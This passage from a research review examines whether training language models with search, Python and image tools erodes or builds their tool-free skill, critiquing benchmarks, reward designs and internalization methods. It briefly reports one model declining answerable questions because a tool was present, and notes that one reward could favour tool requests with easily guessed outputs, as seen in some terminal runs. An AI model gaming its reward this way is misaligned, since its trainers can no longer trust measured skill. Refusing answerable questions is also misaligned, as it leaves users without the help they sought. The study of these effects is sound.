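A model may know an answer and still fail to give it once it starts searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests several recent models on BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require long web searches. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5 per cent of them correctly in at least one of four attempts. The paper also tests the models on BrowseComp-Plus, a version with a fixed collection of documents, after deleting every document that supported the correct answer. The models could still search but found only irrelevant or misleading text.

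All six models in this comparison did worse with this search engine than with none. The average score fell from 26.1 to 6.2 per cent. MiniMax M2.5 scored only 8.0 per cent with the search engine, and Kimi-K2.6 scored 2.3 per cent with it, compared with 25.5 per cent without. The scores without search seem to come from the original BrowseComp, so the two tests may not use exactly the same questions, but that could hardly explain drops this large.

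The models' weights didn't change between the tests, so they could still produce the missing answers, but searching kept them from doing so. Some models may have followed a misleading document to a wrong answer. Others may have used their whole budget looking for support, or declined to give an answer they couldn't confirm. Declining would count as a failure here, although users often want a research assistant to do that. Comparing the shares of wrong answers and non-answers would help distinguish these cases.

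The experiment shows that a low score from a model using a poor search engine is bad evidence of what the model knows. To measure retained facts, an experimenter should remove the search engine and its instructions rather than let the engine return useless results. The experiment does not show that search training erased knowledge, because it includes no closed-book scores from before the training.

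High scores with search are also hard to interpret, because models with similar scores can differ widely in how much they can answer from memory. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored about 73 per cent with search and 44.5 per cent without it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about 70 per cent with search and 20.4 per cent without it.

### When the query already contains the answer

A model can also use a search engine to confirm something it remembers. A model asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might search for "1900 Olympics Paris" instead of "1900 Olympics host city". The search then looks like the source of the answer, even though the model supplied it from memory.

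In *DeepRetrieval*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that models put remembered answers into their queries in this way. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions as search queries, and based its reward on how high the first passage containing the answer ranked in the results. The table shows how often the top-ranked passage contained the answer.

| Who wrote the query | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
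|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original question) | 21.9% | 48.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 35.8% | 59.6% | 30.4% |
| Small model before training | 25.0% | 44.4% | 28.4% |
| Small model after training | 35.5% | 58.4% | 38.5% |

GPT-4o, a much larger model, improved the results on two sets of general-knowledge questions but made them worse on SQuAD, whose questions people wrote about particular paragraphs. Putting remembered answers in the queries would produce this pattern, because a large model has memorized more trivia than details of individual paragraphs. But SQuAD questions often share words with the paragraph they came from, so almost any rewriting could worsen the results. A direct test would be to delete the answer from each query that contains it and run the search again.

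This kind of search training may give the model some practice at recall. The model writes its first query before it has seen any passage, and the mask doesn't cover queries. If a remembered "Paris" in the query leads to a reward, the update makes the model more likely to produce "Paris" from the question alone. That can make an existing memory more reliable, much as closed-book practice does, but it can't supply a fact the model never had.

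Some of the benefit comes from better searching rather than memory. On a task that involved finding medical publications in PubMed, the trained model's queries retrieved 65 per cent of the relevant papers, compared with under 7 per cent before training. The model is probably too small to have memorized the right lists of papers, so it must have learned a good deal about how to write PubMed queries.

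*LiveBrowseComp* found something similar in larger models. In more than half of their queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. Such information can be either a remembered answer or a guess about where to look. When a search returned supporting evidence, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

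### Which facts are worth keeping

*LiveBrowseComp* also introduces 335 new questions where memory should not help. Each depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before it was written, such as a detail of a recent sports match or earthquake. Every model tested scored below 2 per cent without search. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about as much effort for both sets.

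A recent fact of this kind may never change, and a later model could learn it. Other facts, such as film revenues, league standings and chart positions, can change within weeks, so the researchers left them out to keep their answers stable. For such facts, a model gains more from knowing where to look and how to check the date than from remembering a value.

Song and colleagues justify memorization by arguing that everything the search engine returns is correct. Their copy of Wikipedia dates from 2019, so it still has the right founding year for Citibank, but its name for the bank's chief executive is out of date. A model that had memorized both facts while learning to search less often would have no reason to look up either one.

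## Finished models compared with their tools on and off

Outsiders who lack the starting checkpoint and a control model trained without tools can still give a finished model the same questions with its tools on and off. The difference in results shows how tool access affects the model's behaviour, but not what the model learned from training with tools.

### Easy and hard problems

Zeng and colleagues compared 16 models with and without a Python interpreter on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school word problems. Each model first tried every problem eight times without Python. Problems it got right in at least half of those attempts counted as easy for that model, and the rest as hard. The model then tried each problem eight more times with Python available but optional.

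| Average accuracy, without → with Python | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Six large models reached through an online service | 93.2% → 86.4% | 16.4% → 46.0% |
| Four models trained by reinforcement learning to use Python | 93.2% → 89.9% | 18.3% → 29.1% |
| Six general-purpose open models | 95.8% → 81.3% | 14.1% → 15.6% |

Results varied widely around the averages. On hard problems, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 11.9 to 62.9 per cent, but GPT-5.2 rose only from 11.2 to 17.0. Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, lost 49 points on easy problems and 14 on hard ones. SimpleTIR-7B, one of the models trained to use Python, gained 7 points on easy problems.

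Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 45 points on hard problems with Python, but Python's arithmetic probably doesn't explain the gain. Only 360 problems counted as easy for it, compared with 1,092 for the much weaker Llama 3.2. Something other than difficulty, perhaps the format of its answers, must have lowered its tool-free score.

### How sorting produces part of the result

The sorting exaggerates both the drop on easy problems and the gain on hard ones. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model solves a problem, so the group a problem is put in depends partly on luck.

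Suppose a model working without a tool has a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem in a set. If it tries each problem eight times, it will succeed at least four times on about 64 per cent of them. Those problems count as easy, with an average score of 61 per cent, and the rest count as hard, with an average of 31 per cent. If the model makes eight fresh attempts at each problem, again without a tool, both groups will average about 50 per cent. The easy group will have dropped by 11 points and the hard group will have gained 19, although neither the model nor its tools have changed.

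This distortion is small for problems the model almost always solves, because good luck can hardly raise their scores. It is larger for borderline problems. Hu and colleagues avoided it by calculating the tool gap over all 6,431 test questions, without sorting them by score.

The same can be done with the GSM8K results by weighting each group by its number of problems, and 13 of the 15 models with published group sizes still did worse with Python. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points on easy problems and gained 51 on hard ones, for a net loss of about 2 points. GPT-5.2 lost 4 points overall and Llama 3.2 lost 43, while SimpleTIR-7B gained 10. So the losses are real for most models, but splitting the results by difficulty makes the tool look more helpful on hard problems than it was.

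Zeng and colleagues also sorted problems by how often Qwen3-8B solved them in 1,024 attempts without tools, enough that chance had little effect on the sorting. Access to Python still lowered the model's accuracy on problems it solved more than about 80 per cent of the time without tools. Python helped most on problems the model solved 20 to 40 per cent of the time without tools.

### Too many calls and too few

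In the test with 1,024 attempts, models did not call tools only when they needed them, since calls did not become rarer as tool-free accuracy rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems that it nearly always solved without tools, and often made none on problems that it almost never solved.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, used a stricter test of need, counting a tool as unnecessary only if the model answered correctly in all ten tool-free attempts. On 4,000 arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B called a calculator on 45 per cent of the problems where it didn't need one. Llama 3.2 instead answered without the calculator on 75 per cent of the problems where it did need one. The strict rule inflates the 75 per cent figure somewhat, since a model that is right 95 per cent of the time will fail at least one of ten attempts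 on 40 per cent of problems.

On factual questions with a search engine, Qwen3-8B sometimes searched when it didn't need to, but more often failed to search when it did. Cheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, one to detect whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether the model would call it. Most of the mistaken decisions arose between the internal signal of need and the decision to call the tool, which suggests that the models often had usable information about whether they needed the tool but did not act on it.

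Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which does not penalise tool calls, can push a model strongly towards overusing tools. When Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, its calls per competition problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. Their introduction says calls rose by 65 per cent during training, but that figure matches a different comparison, in which models trained to use Python averaged 1.42 calls on easy school problems and general-purpose open models averaged 0.86. These groups differ in more than their training with tools.

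They then continued training with a reward that took account of economy. A wrong answer still earned −1, but a correct one earned 1 minus 0.05 for each call. If t is the chance of success with one call and s the chance without any, calling now pays only when

1.95t > 2s

or when s is below 97.5 per cent of t. On a problem that the model solves 98 per cent of the time alone, a call can no longer pay, however reliable the tool.

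| Accuracy and calls per problem | School problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, outcome reward | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B model, economy included | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B model, outcome reward | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| 32B model, economy included | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

Averaged over the three sets, tool calls fell by 66.7 per cent for the smaller model and 60.7 per cent for the larger, with little change in accuracy. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 4-point loss on AIME 2024 is little more than one problem.

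Many of the original calls were therefore unnecessary. The larger model averaged 0.1 calls per school problem, so it must have solved at least 85 per cent of these problems without calling Python. But the paper gives no tool-free scores for the models trained with the new reward, so we can't tell whether they gained skill or just stopped making redundant calls. Dropping redundant calls would be enough to explain the result on the school problems, which similar models could already solve without tools.

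### What the tool-free scores suggest about removal

A Stanford student paper that gradually withdrew a calculator during Countdown training cites *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* as evidence that accuracy collapses when a tool is removed. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* has no experiment that tests this, and it uses tool-free scores only to sort problems. The one exception is a note in an appendix that the models trained to use Python had the fewest easy problems, which might reflect a decline in their own reasoning.

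The counts give this remark little support. On GSM8K, the models trained to use Python averaged 1,216 easy problems and the general-purpose open models averaged 1,211. On the 60 AIME problems, the Python-trained models averaged 6 and the open models 12, but one open model, Qwen3-8B, accounts for most of that difference.

A better comparison is between a trained model and the model it started as. Two of the models trained to use Python, ReTool-7B and ReTool-32B, started as Qwen2.5 models that are also in the test. Combining the results for the easy and hard groups gives their accuracy without tools before and after training.

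| Tool-free accuracy, before → after | School problems | AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 91.6% → 85.8% | 16% → 4% |
| 32B | 95.4% → 94.9% | 16% → 18% |

The smaller model seems to have lost some tool-free accuracy and the larger one almost none. Training began with supervised fine-tuning on tool use, so the loss may have come before reinforcement learning. The study also had no control trained without tools, and it did not count how many failed attempts contained a call to the missing interpreter.

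The measurements may be unreliable. The group figures show the untrained 7B model scoring about 88 per cent on school problems with Python, but another table in the same paper shows 60.7 per cent. That gap is far larger than any change on school problems in the table above.

### When a tool hurts without being used

A tool can affect a model's answers even when the model does not call it. With tools on, GPT-5.2 scored 4.3 points lower on easy school problems, although it made only one call per ten problems. For the calls alone to explain the drop, over 40 per cent of them would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

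Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues tested this directly in *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026). They wrote 500 simple questions in ten subjects and offered six models a related tool that could not help, such as a current-weather lookup for a question about which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Correct answers fell from 98.2 to 63.5 per cent. They did not sort the questions by score, so regression towards the average can't explain the drop.

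Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 99.4 to 23.4 per cent when it had a tool available, although it called the tool on only 7.8 per cent of questions. Without a tool, it correctly identified an anemometer, but with a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B were almost unaffected. When Paturi and colleagues added a short instruction saying that tools are optional and do not limit what the model may answer, Flash-Lite recovered to 64.4 per cent and Llama 3.3 rose from 38.0 to 83.6 per cent, which shows that the models still had knowledge they had not been using.

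A tool can also hurt a model's performance because using it takes up space and interrupts the model's reasoning. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, separated this harm from the benefit of the tool's information. They tested six open models with working tools, with no tools, and with tools that always returned "no information". The figures below are averages over the six models.

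| Subject | Reasoning without tools | Tools that return nothing | Working tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 77% | 65% | 68% |
| Financial tables | 70% | 45% | 53% |
| Properties of molecules | 53% | 44% | 92% |

Having to work through the tool system lowered mathematics scores by about 12 points, and the calculator and equation solver recovered only 3 of them. For molecules, where the tool answered the whole question, its information added 48 points. These effects aren't fully separated, because useless replies may also change how often a model calls the tools. The models also had to use an unfamiliar text format within a fixed length limit. Training might reduce the loss from using the tool system, as it did for Ma and colleagues' image models.

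### Solutions reached by computation

A model that uses code to reach a correct answer may also give weaker reasoning than it would have given alone. To study this, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, collected competition mathematics problems on which Python helps but isn't enough by itself. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these problems with and without a code interpreter.

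Average accuracy rose from 37.8 to 43.3 per cent with code. Among correct answers, the share of reference solution steps that the models omitted also rose, from 46.2 to 48.8 per cent. A judge comparing each model's two solutions preferred the one written without code 52.4 per cent of the time. With code, the models made fewer arithmetic errors but more logical errors and more unsupported assumptions.

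OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 are exceptions to the pattern. With code, o4-mini gained by far the most accuracy, from 45.1 to 64.4 per cent, and the judge narrowly preferred its solutions. Claude Opus 4 rose from 28.0 to 40.5 per cent, and the judge preferred its solutions with code in 58.6 per cent of comparisons. Both models still left out slightly more reference steps when they used code. At the other extreme, GPT-4.1-mini lost a little accuracy with code, and the judge also rated its reasoning worse.

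Scoring only correct answers can make reasoning look worse than it is. With code, o4-mini solved at least 193 problems that it had failed without code, and these were probably harder. If its solutions to them left out about 52 per cent of the reference steps, that would explain the entire rise in its average from 45.5 to 47.6 per cent, even if nothing changed on the problems it could already solve. Comparing only the problems it solved both with and without code would remove this effect.

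The results also rely heavily on one model, GPT-5, which selected the problems, counted the missing steps and compared the solutions, including its own. In a check on 40 problems, two of the researchers both agreed with 76 per cent of its selections. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that counting missing steps can penalize a valid solution that uses a different method from the reference solution.

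The gap in reasoning widened as models made more tool calls, but harder problems may both require more calls and lead to worse reasoning. *Beyond Accuracy* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that attempts using more computing resources were less often correct. Both results are correlations, so neither shows that an extra call makes an answer worse.

Whether missing steps are a fault depends on what the problem requires. One problem is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers in which the product of two, plus the product of another two, equals the product of the remaining two. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program that tried all the pairings up to some limit and found the three correct sets. It then wrote that this strongly suggested there were no others, but it gave no proof.

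A little algebra would have completed the argument. If n is the smallest number, the largest possible product on one side is (n + 4)(n + 5), and the smallest possible sum on the other is n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2). The two sides can be equal only if

n² − 3n − 18 ≤ 0

so n is at most 6. Once the model has shown this, a program that checks the six remaining values gives a complete proof. The fault lies in failing to show that the search covers every case, and not in using a search. If a user wants only the number, as in AIME problems, a correct answer without a proof may be all that is needed.

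The missing reasoning steps show that a model skips work when it has code, but not that it lacks the skill to do that work. When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to treat code and its output only as hints, it gave fuller reasoning, although its accuracy fell from 27.0 to 25.1 per cent.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these comparisons. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on problems such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The models had to give a valid arrangement or correctly state that none existed. With tools, they could run Python and call solvers.

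On an easier set of 266 problems, ten models scored higher with tools and two scored lower. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 82.7 to 71.8 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 74.4 to 71.4. Some 2026 models therefore still do worse with tools on manageable problems.

On a harder set of 329 problems, GPT-5.5's score rose from 66.9 to 80.9 per cent with tools on, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 18.5 to 70.5. The paper reports a mean gain of 28 points, which matches the average for its six leading closed models; the average across all 12 models was about 20. Selection may have contributed a little to the gains, because the harder set included only problems that at least one leading model had failed.

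Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly judged whether a solution existed on 72 per cent of the hard problems, but gave a fully correct answer on only 18.5 per cent. Its main difficulty was finding a valid arrangement, which is what a solver does. Pati and colleagues ran the model without extended reasoning, so some of its 52-point gain with tools may reflect its lack of time to search on its own.

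A model with a large tool gap like this one may still be able to solve some of the same problems without the tool. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examined two image agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme. Of the problems they solved with tools, 93.2 and 96.0 per cent respectively were also solved in at least one setting without tools. However, counting a success in any of several settings makes the overlap look larger. A problem with an even chance of being solved in each of three independent settings would be solved at least once 87.5 per cent of the time.

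### How the surroundings change a score

Even the limit on tool calls can change a model's apparent ability. Pati and colleagues replayed their recorded attempts with a limit of four rounds of tool use instead of eight, and accuracy fell by up to 37 points. A model that knew about the lower limit might have planned better, so the true loss is probably smaller.

The software around a model, often called a harness, can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent in one that uses features designed by OpenAI. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests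 and condenses long conversations.

This comparison varies memory rather than turning a tool on and off, and its two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. With both at maximum effort, the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent. With reasoning effort set to none, they were 35.2 and 96.7 per cent.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could retain its reasoning and condense the conversation.

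Ignoring the harness can badly distort a comparison between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats results from that harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

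## Changes to training meant to leave more skill in the model

An outcome reward does not encourage a model to keep a skill that a tool can replace, and researchers have tried to change this in two ways. Some penalize needless tool calls or at least withhold reward for them. Others remove the tool during training and teach the model to produce what the tool would have returned. Several of the resulting papers claim internalization, but few test the model without tools, and fewer compare it with a no-tool control.

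### A price on each call

The simplest change pays less for a correct answer that took more calls. OTC, which Wang, Qian and colleagues introduced in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (2025), estimates how many calls a problem needs from the model's own attempts, using the smallest number of calls in any correct one. If an attempt makes m calls and that smallest number is n, then in outline

reward = correctness × g(m, n)

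where correctness is 1 or 0, and g equals 1 when m = n and falls towards 0 as m grows. A wrong answer earns nothing, however few calls it took. The estimate of n depends partly on luck, though. If seven attempts find an answer with two searches each and an eighth guesses it without searching, n is 0 and the seven careful attempts all lose reward.

*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) compares OTC with ordinary search training and with its own method. The table gives average accuracy, with searches per question in parentheses.

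| Training | Questions needing several searches | Questions needing one search |
|---|---|---|
| 4B model, ordinary | 45.4% (3.16) | 55.0% (1.41) |
| 4B model, OTC | 41.3% (2.06) | 54.9% (1.02) |
| 4B model, Chen and colleagues' method | 46.8% (2.60) | 55.9% (1.16) |
| 7B model, ordinary | 43.2% (3.77) | 54.0% (1.05) |
| 7B model, OTC | 40.7% (1.56) | 53.9% (1.00) |
| 7B model, Chen and colleagues' method | 45.2% (2.94) | 54.6% (1.00) |

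OTC lowered scores by 4.1 and 2.5 points on the questions that need several searches and hardly at all on the others. The models apparently skipped some searches they needed. They may have become better at answering from memory, but the search engine was on in all of these tests, so they didn't measure that.

### Refusing the calls

*AdaTIR* trains models with a Python interpreter and charges for calls only on problems that the model finds fairly easy. Let φ be the share of the model's attempts at a problem that fail. A correct attempt with N calls, out of a maximum of four, earns

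reward = 1 − λ sin(πN / 8), if φ < 0.8

and the full 1 if φ is 0.8 or more. The constant λ sets the general level of the price. The first call costs 0.38λ and the fourth adds only 0.08λ, so most of the pressure is against calling at all. "Fairly easy" is a generous description, since a problem qualifies if 4 of 16 attempts succeed.

Putting this reward straight into GRPO causes trouble, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. Suppose that all four attempts at a problem are correct and one of them called Python. That attempt gets an advantage of −1.73, just as it would if it had been the only wrong answer in the group, and this holds however small λ is. The final method therefore works out separate advantages for correctness and for economy, and gives a correct attempt

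A = A_correct + 0.9 × A_calls

after limiting A_calls to the range ±(0.99 × |A_correct| + 0.0001). In a group with both right and wrong answers, a correct attempt then keeps at least about a tenth of its positive advantage. In a group with only right answers, A_correct is zero and the economy term can't exceed 0.00009 in size. So the problems that the model always solves hardly train it to stop calling, although calls are least useful there. Nearly all the pressure comes from problems that it solves some of the time.

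The habit of not calling Python still spread to easy problems. On GSM8K's school maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 0.02 calls, compared with 0.83 for a model trained by ordinary GRPO with Python, and its accuracy was 92.8 per cent against 91.0. On the AIME 2024 competition, it made 1.45 calls instead of 2.02 and scored 37.1 per cent against 33.8. It did slightly worse on another competition, AMC 2023, scoring 72.3 per cent against 74.7.

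Unlike most work of this kind, the paper also tests its models with tool calls forbidden. When a model tries to run code, the software returns a message that its budget is used up and that it should continue reasoning. In this test, the model trained with a penalty on calls scored 4.8 points higher on AIME 2024 than the one trained without it. The paper doesn't give the model size for this result, but the GSM8K figures beside it are those of the 7-billion-parameter model. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 4.8 points is about one and a half problems, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

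The paper presents this lead as proof that the model has internalized reasoning. But the comparison model had trained with Python freely available, so it would probably keep writing code even when the software would not run it. Both models had trained with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, so code that never runs can use up the tokens needed for an answer. Ma and colleagues' image models scored more than 4.8 points lower when they were offered a tool and then denied it, so a difference in how often the two models try to use Python could account for the whole lead. Testing the same two models with a prompt that doesn't mention Python would show how much of the lead remains, and a control trained without tools would show whether training with Python had helped at all.

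One of the paper's examples shows how a model can make fewer tool calls without learning anything. A candle melts by 2 centimetres an hour and burns from one o'clock to five. The model trained without a penalty on tool calls works out that the candle loses 8 centimetres, then writes a program to multiply 2 by 4. The model trained with the penalty does the same reasoning and answers 8 without writing a program.

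Other evidence in the paper is also ambiguous. Among the GSM8K problems that only one of the two models got wrong, 91.6 per cent of the price-trained model's failures came from steps it did itself but should have given to Python, compared with 32.8 per cent for the other model. The paper presents this as a sign that the model has internalized most of the reasoning, but a model that had merely stopped calling Python, without getting better at arithmetic, would show the same shift.

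### Practising with and without the tool

Chen and colleagues' method makes the model attempt every training question both ways, several times with a search engine and eight times without. They then pick one attempt for the model to imitate, depending on which way worked:

| With search | Without search | What the model imitates |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | No success | The correct attempt with the fewest searches |
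| At least one success | At least one success | A correct attempt without search |
| No success | At least one success | A correct attempt without search |
| No success | No success | Nothing |

Chen and colleagues add the imitation loss to the ordinary GRPO loss at a small weight, with 0.05 working best. Above about 0.2, accuracy fell sharply because the model stopped making searches it needed. Removing the examples in which only search had worked also lowered accuracy, from 46.9 to 43.6 per cent, which is below the 45.4 per cent from ordinary training.

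This method is more likely to build skill than a penalty on tool calls, because it trains the model directly on its own successful attempts without the tool. If the model recalls an answer in one attempt out of eight, training it to imitate that attempt should make the answer easier to recall. Like other practice without the tool, this method can't supply a fact that the model never recalls.

Chen and colleagues say that their 7-billion-parameter model internalized knowledge during training, because the share of training questions it could answer both with and without search rose by 4.2 points between the first 40 steps and steps 201 to 240. But some of that rise must have come from questions that the model could already answer alone and learned to answer with search, since the share it answered only without search fell. The total share it could answer without search therefore rose by less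 than 4.2 points. Ordinary search training might also produce a rise of that size, and the paper doesn't give the same count for it.

The missing test would take little extra work. The method already collects eight tool-free attempts at every question, so Chen and colleagues could plot tool-free accuracy over the whole of training. For comparison, they could collect the same attempts from the ordinary GRPO model without training on them.

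### Credit for each part of a search

Kumar and colleagues leave the outcome reward alone and change how training shares it out. Their method, CARL, cuts an attempt into pieces wherever the model uses a tool. For one search, the pieces are writing the query, summarizing what came back, and giving the answer. A value model, trained on the model's own past attempts, estimates the chance of a correct answer at each boundary. The advantage of a piece is the change in that estimate:

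A = V(after) − V(before)

For the last piece, the actual reward of 1 or 0 takes the place of V(after).

In one attempt described in the paper, the model has to say when the director of a film was born. The search returns a passage with the director's name and year of birth, and the value model's estimate rises by 0.28. The model's summary then keeps the name but omits the year, and the estimate drops by 0.22. If the estimate were 0.30 before the search, it would rise to 0.58 and then fall to 0.36, and a wrong final answer would get an advantage of −0.36. The three advantages would add up to −0.30, the reward of 0 minus the starting estimate. The good query gets a positive advantage here, whereas GRPO would have penalized it along with the bad summary.

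An unnecessary search barely changes the estimate, so its advantage is near zero. The method doesn't penalise these searches, but the trained model made far fewer of them. Kumar and colleagues looked at questions that the untrained 7-billion-parameter model had answered correctly at least once in five attempts without tools. With tools available to both models, their trained model used one on 38.6 per cent of these questions, compared with 82.6 per cent for a model trained with ordinary PPO. Its accuracy was also higher, at 87.0 per cent compared with 77.2 per cent.

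Kumar and colleagues did test their models without tools, and compared them with their starting points.

| Accuracy without tools | 7B, start → trained | 3B, start → trained |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.6% → 91.4% | 85.3% → 85.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.2% → 74.3% | 65.8% → 65.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.7% → 58.5% | 49.1% → 49.3% |

These scores show that the models kept their existing skill, but not that they gained any, even on GSM8K, whose training problems they had practised with Python available. They may have had little room to improve on GSM8K, since the larger model started above 91 per cent. The questions they had practised with a search engine would be a better test, because the untrained models do badly on them without tools. Kumar and colleagues don't report how the trained models score on those questions without tools.

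They also measured what happens when a tool fails. They forced their models to call a search tool on 200 questions that the untrained models could answer, and replaced the results with useless ones. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.5 per cent with working search, 83.0 when the search returned nothing, 79.5 when it returned an unrelated passage and 78.0 when it returned garbled text. The 3-billion-parameter model fell from 77.5 per cent with working search to 69.5 with garbled text. The models therefore lost at most 8 points, but the questions had been chosen because the models could plausibly answer them from memory.

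Kumar and colleagues conclude that training with credit for each segment does not create tool dependence. Their results support this for the models they tested. But they didn't try the useless results or the three benchmarks without tools on the models trained by ordinary PPO or GRPO, so they haven't shown that the new method is the reason. Ordinary training may preserve just as much skill. For example, the search-trained model that Lin and colleagues tested from memory matched its no-tool control.

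### Why fewer calls are weak evidence

In the toy model of two routes, a model that calls its tool less often practises the step more, so a penalty on calls could build skill in principle. But the penalty discourages calls only on steps where the model is already nearly as good as the tool. Suppose that the model gets a step right 95 per cent of the time and the penalty cuts its calls from 95 per cent of attempts to 5 per cent. It then practises the step nineteen times as often, but can improve by at most 5 percentage points. On a step that the model gets right 20 per cent of the time, calling a tool that works 90 per cent of the time still earns more reward, so the model keeps calling it and gets no more practice than before.

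Tool calls can therefore fall sharply while skill barely changes. The same is true with the reward for economy that Zeng and colleagues used. To shift practice to the steps a model does badly, a trainer has to take the tool away even where calling it would be worthwhile.

### Learning to write the tool's output

Cui and colleagues do this in *Tool-to-Self*, and they also teach the model what the missing tool would have returned. Of their three image tools, one reads text, one turns a chart into a table of numbers, and one finds an object and crops the picture around it. The model was Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters.

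Cui and colleagues begin training with questions that the model fails alone but answers once it sees a tool's output. They keep only the computation-bound questions, after raising the resolution of some pictures so that more qualify. A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, writes worked examples with tool calls for these questions, and the smaller model learns to imitate them. Training usually masks the tool's output, but here the smaller model also learns to predict it, at a tenth of the weight given to the rest of the example.

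Reinforcement learning then runs for 600 steps. For example, when asked early on which year had the highest sales in a bar chart, the model calls the chart reader and gets back a table. The chance that the software carries out such a call falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 500 steps. When the software does not carry out a call, the model has to write the table itself and reason from it. The software still runs the real chart reader but hides the output from the model, so that training can compare the two tables.

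The reward has one part for the answer and one for the prediction:

reward = answer + 0.5 × similarity

The answer counts 1 if correct and 0 if not. Similarity measures how well the model's predicted outputs match the real ones, averaged over the withheld calls, and is 0 if no calls were withheld. A correct answer with a table that scores 0.8 for similarity earns 1.4, and a wrong answer with the same table earns 0.4.

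The last component is self-distillation. A copy of the model sees the real table and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model, which sees only its own table, learns to match those probabilities. Cui and colleagues apply this only when the copy with the real table gets the answer right. The reward scores the table the model produced, while self-distillation trains the model to draw the right conclusion from a correct table.

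Under this reward, a correct answer scores 1 without a call and up to 1.5 with a well-predicted one, which encourages the model to keep writing calls after the tools are gone, and it did. In the finished model, a call states what to look at, and the model then writes its own account of what it sees. The reward could also favour requests whose output is easy to guess, as happened in some of Shrivastava and colleagues' terminal runs. Cui and colleagues report no such problem, and the average similarity reached 0.78 late in training, when the model was writing nearly all the outputs itself.

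### How much the withdrawn tools contributed

Cui and colleagues include a control that most other work lacks. It starts from the same fine-tuned model and goes through the same reinforcement learning, with no tools and only an outcome reward. The table shows the average over three groups of benchmarks and the internalization rate on computation-bound questions.

| Training | Average score | Internalization rate |
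|---|---|---|
| No-tool control | 70.8 | – |
| Full method | 74.3 | 0.42 |
| Tools cut off all at once at step 250 | 72.5 | 0.27 |
| No prediction of tool output in fine-tuning | 71.5 | 0.18 |
| No similarity reward and no self-distillation | 72.1 | 0.16 |
| Price on calls in place of withdrawal | 71.9 | 0.13 |
| Distillation from tool outputs only | 73.0 | not reported |

The full method scored 3.5 points higher than the control on average and higher on every benchmark. The internalization rate leaves out questions that only the control solves, but the higher total score shows that the model gained more than it lost. Ordinary reinforcement learning with tools had reached an internalization rate of about 0.14.

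The full method's largest lead over the control on a single benchmark was on V*, a test of finding small details, where it scored 85.2 and the control scored 73.3. But the original model scored 78.5 before this training, so about 5 of those 12 points come from the control getting worse. Some models that still use their tools score higher, such as Mini-o3 with 88.2 on V*.

Gradually withdrawing tools seems to have done little by itself. Without the similarity reward and self-distillation, it gave an internalization rate of 0.16, hardly above that of ordinary training with tools. Similarly, the Countdown model whose calculator was gradually withdrawn only matched its no-tool control. Penalizing tool calls, with a rate of 0.13, did no more for internalization than ordinary training. The model improved most when training showed it what the tool would have returned.

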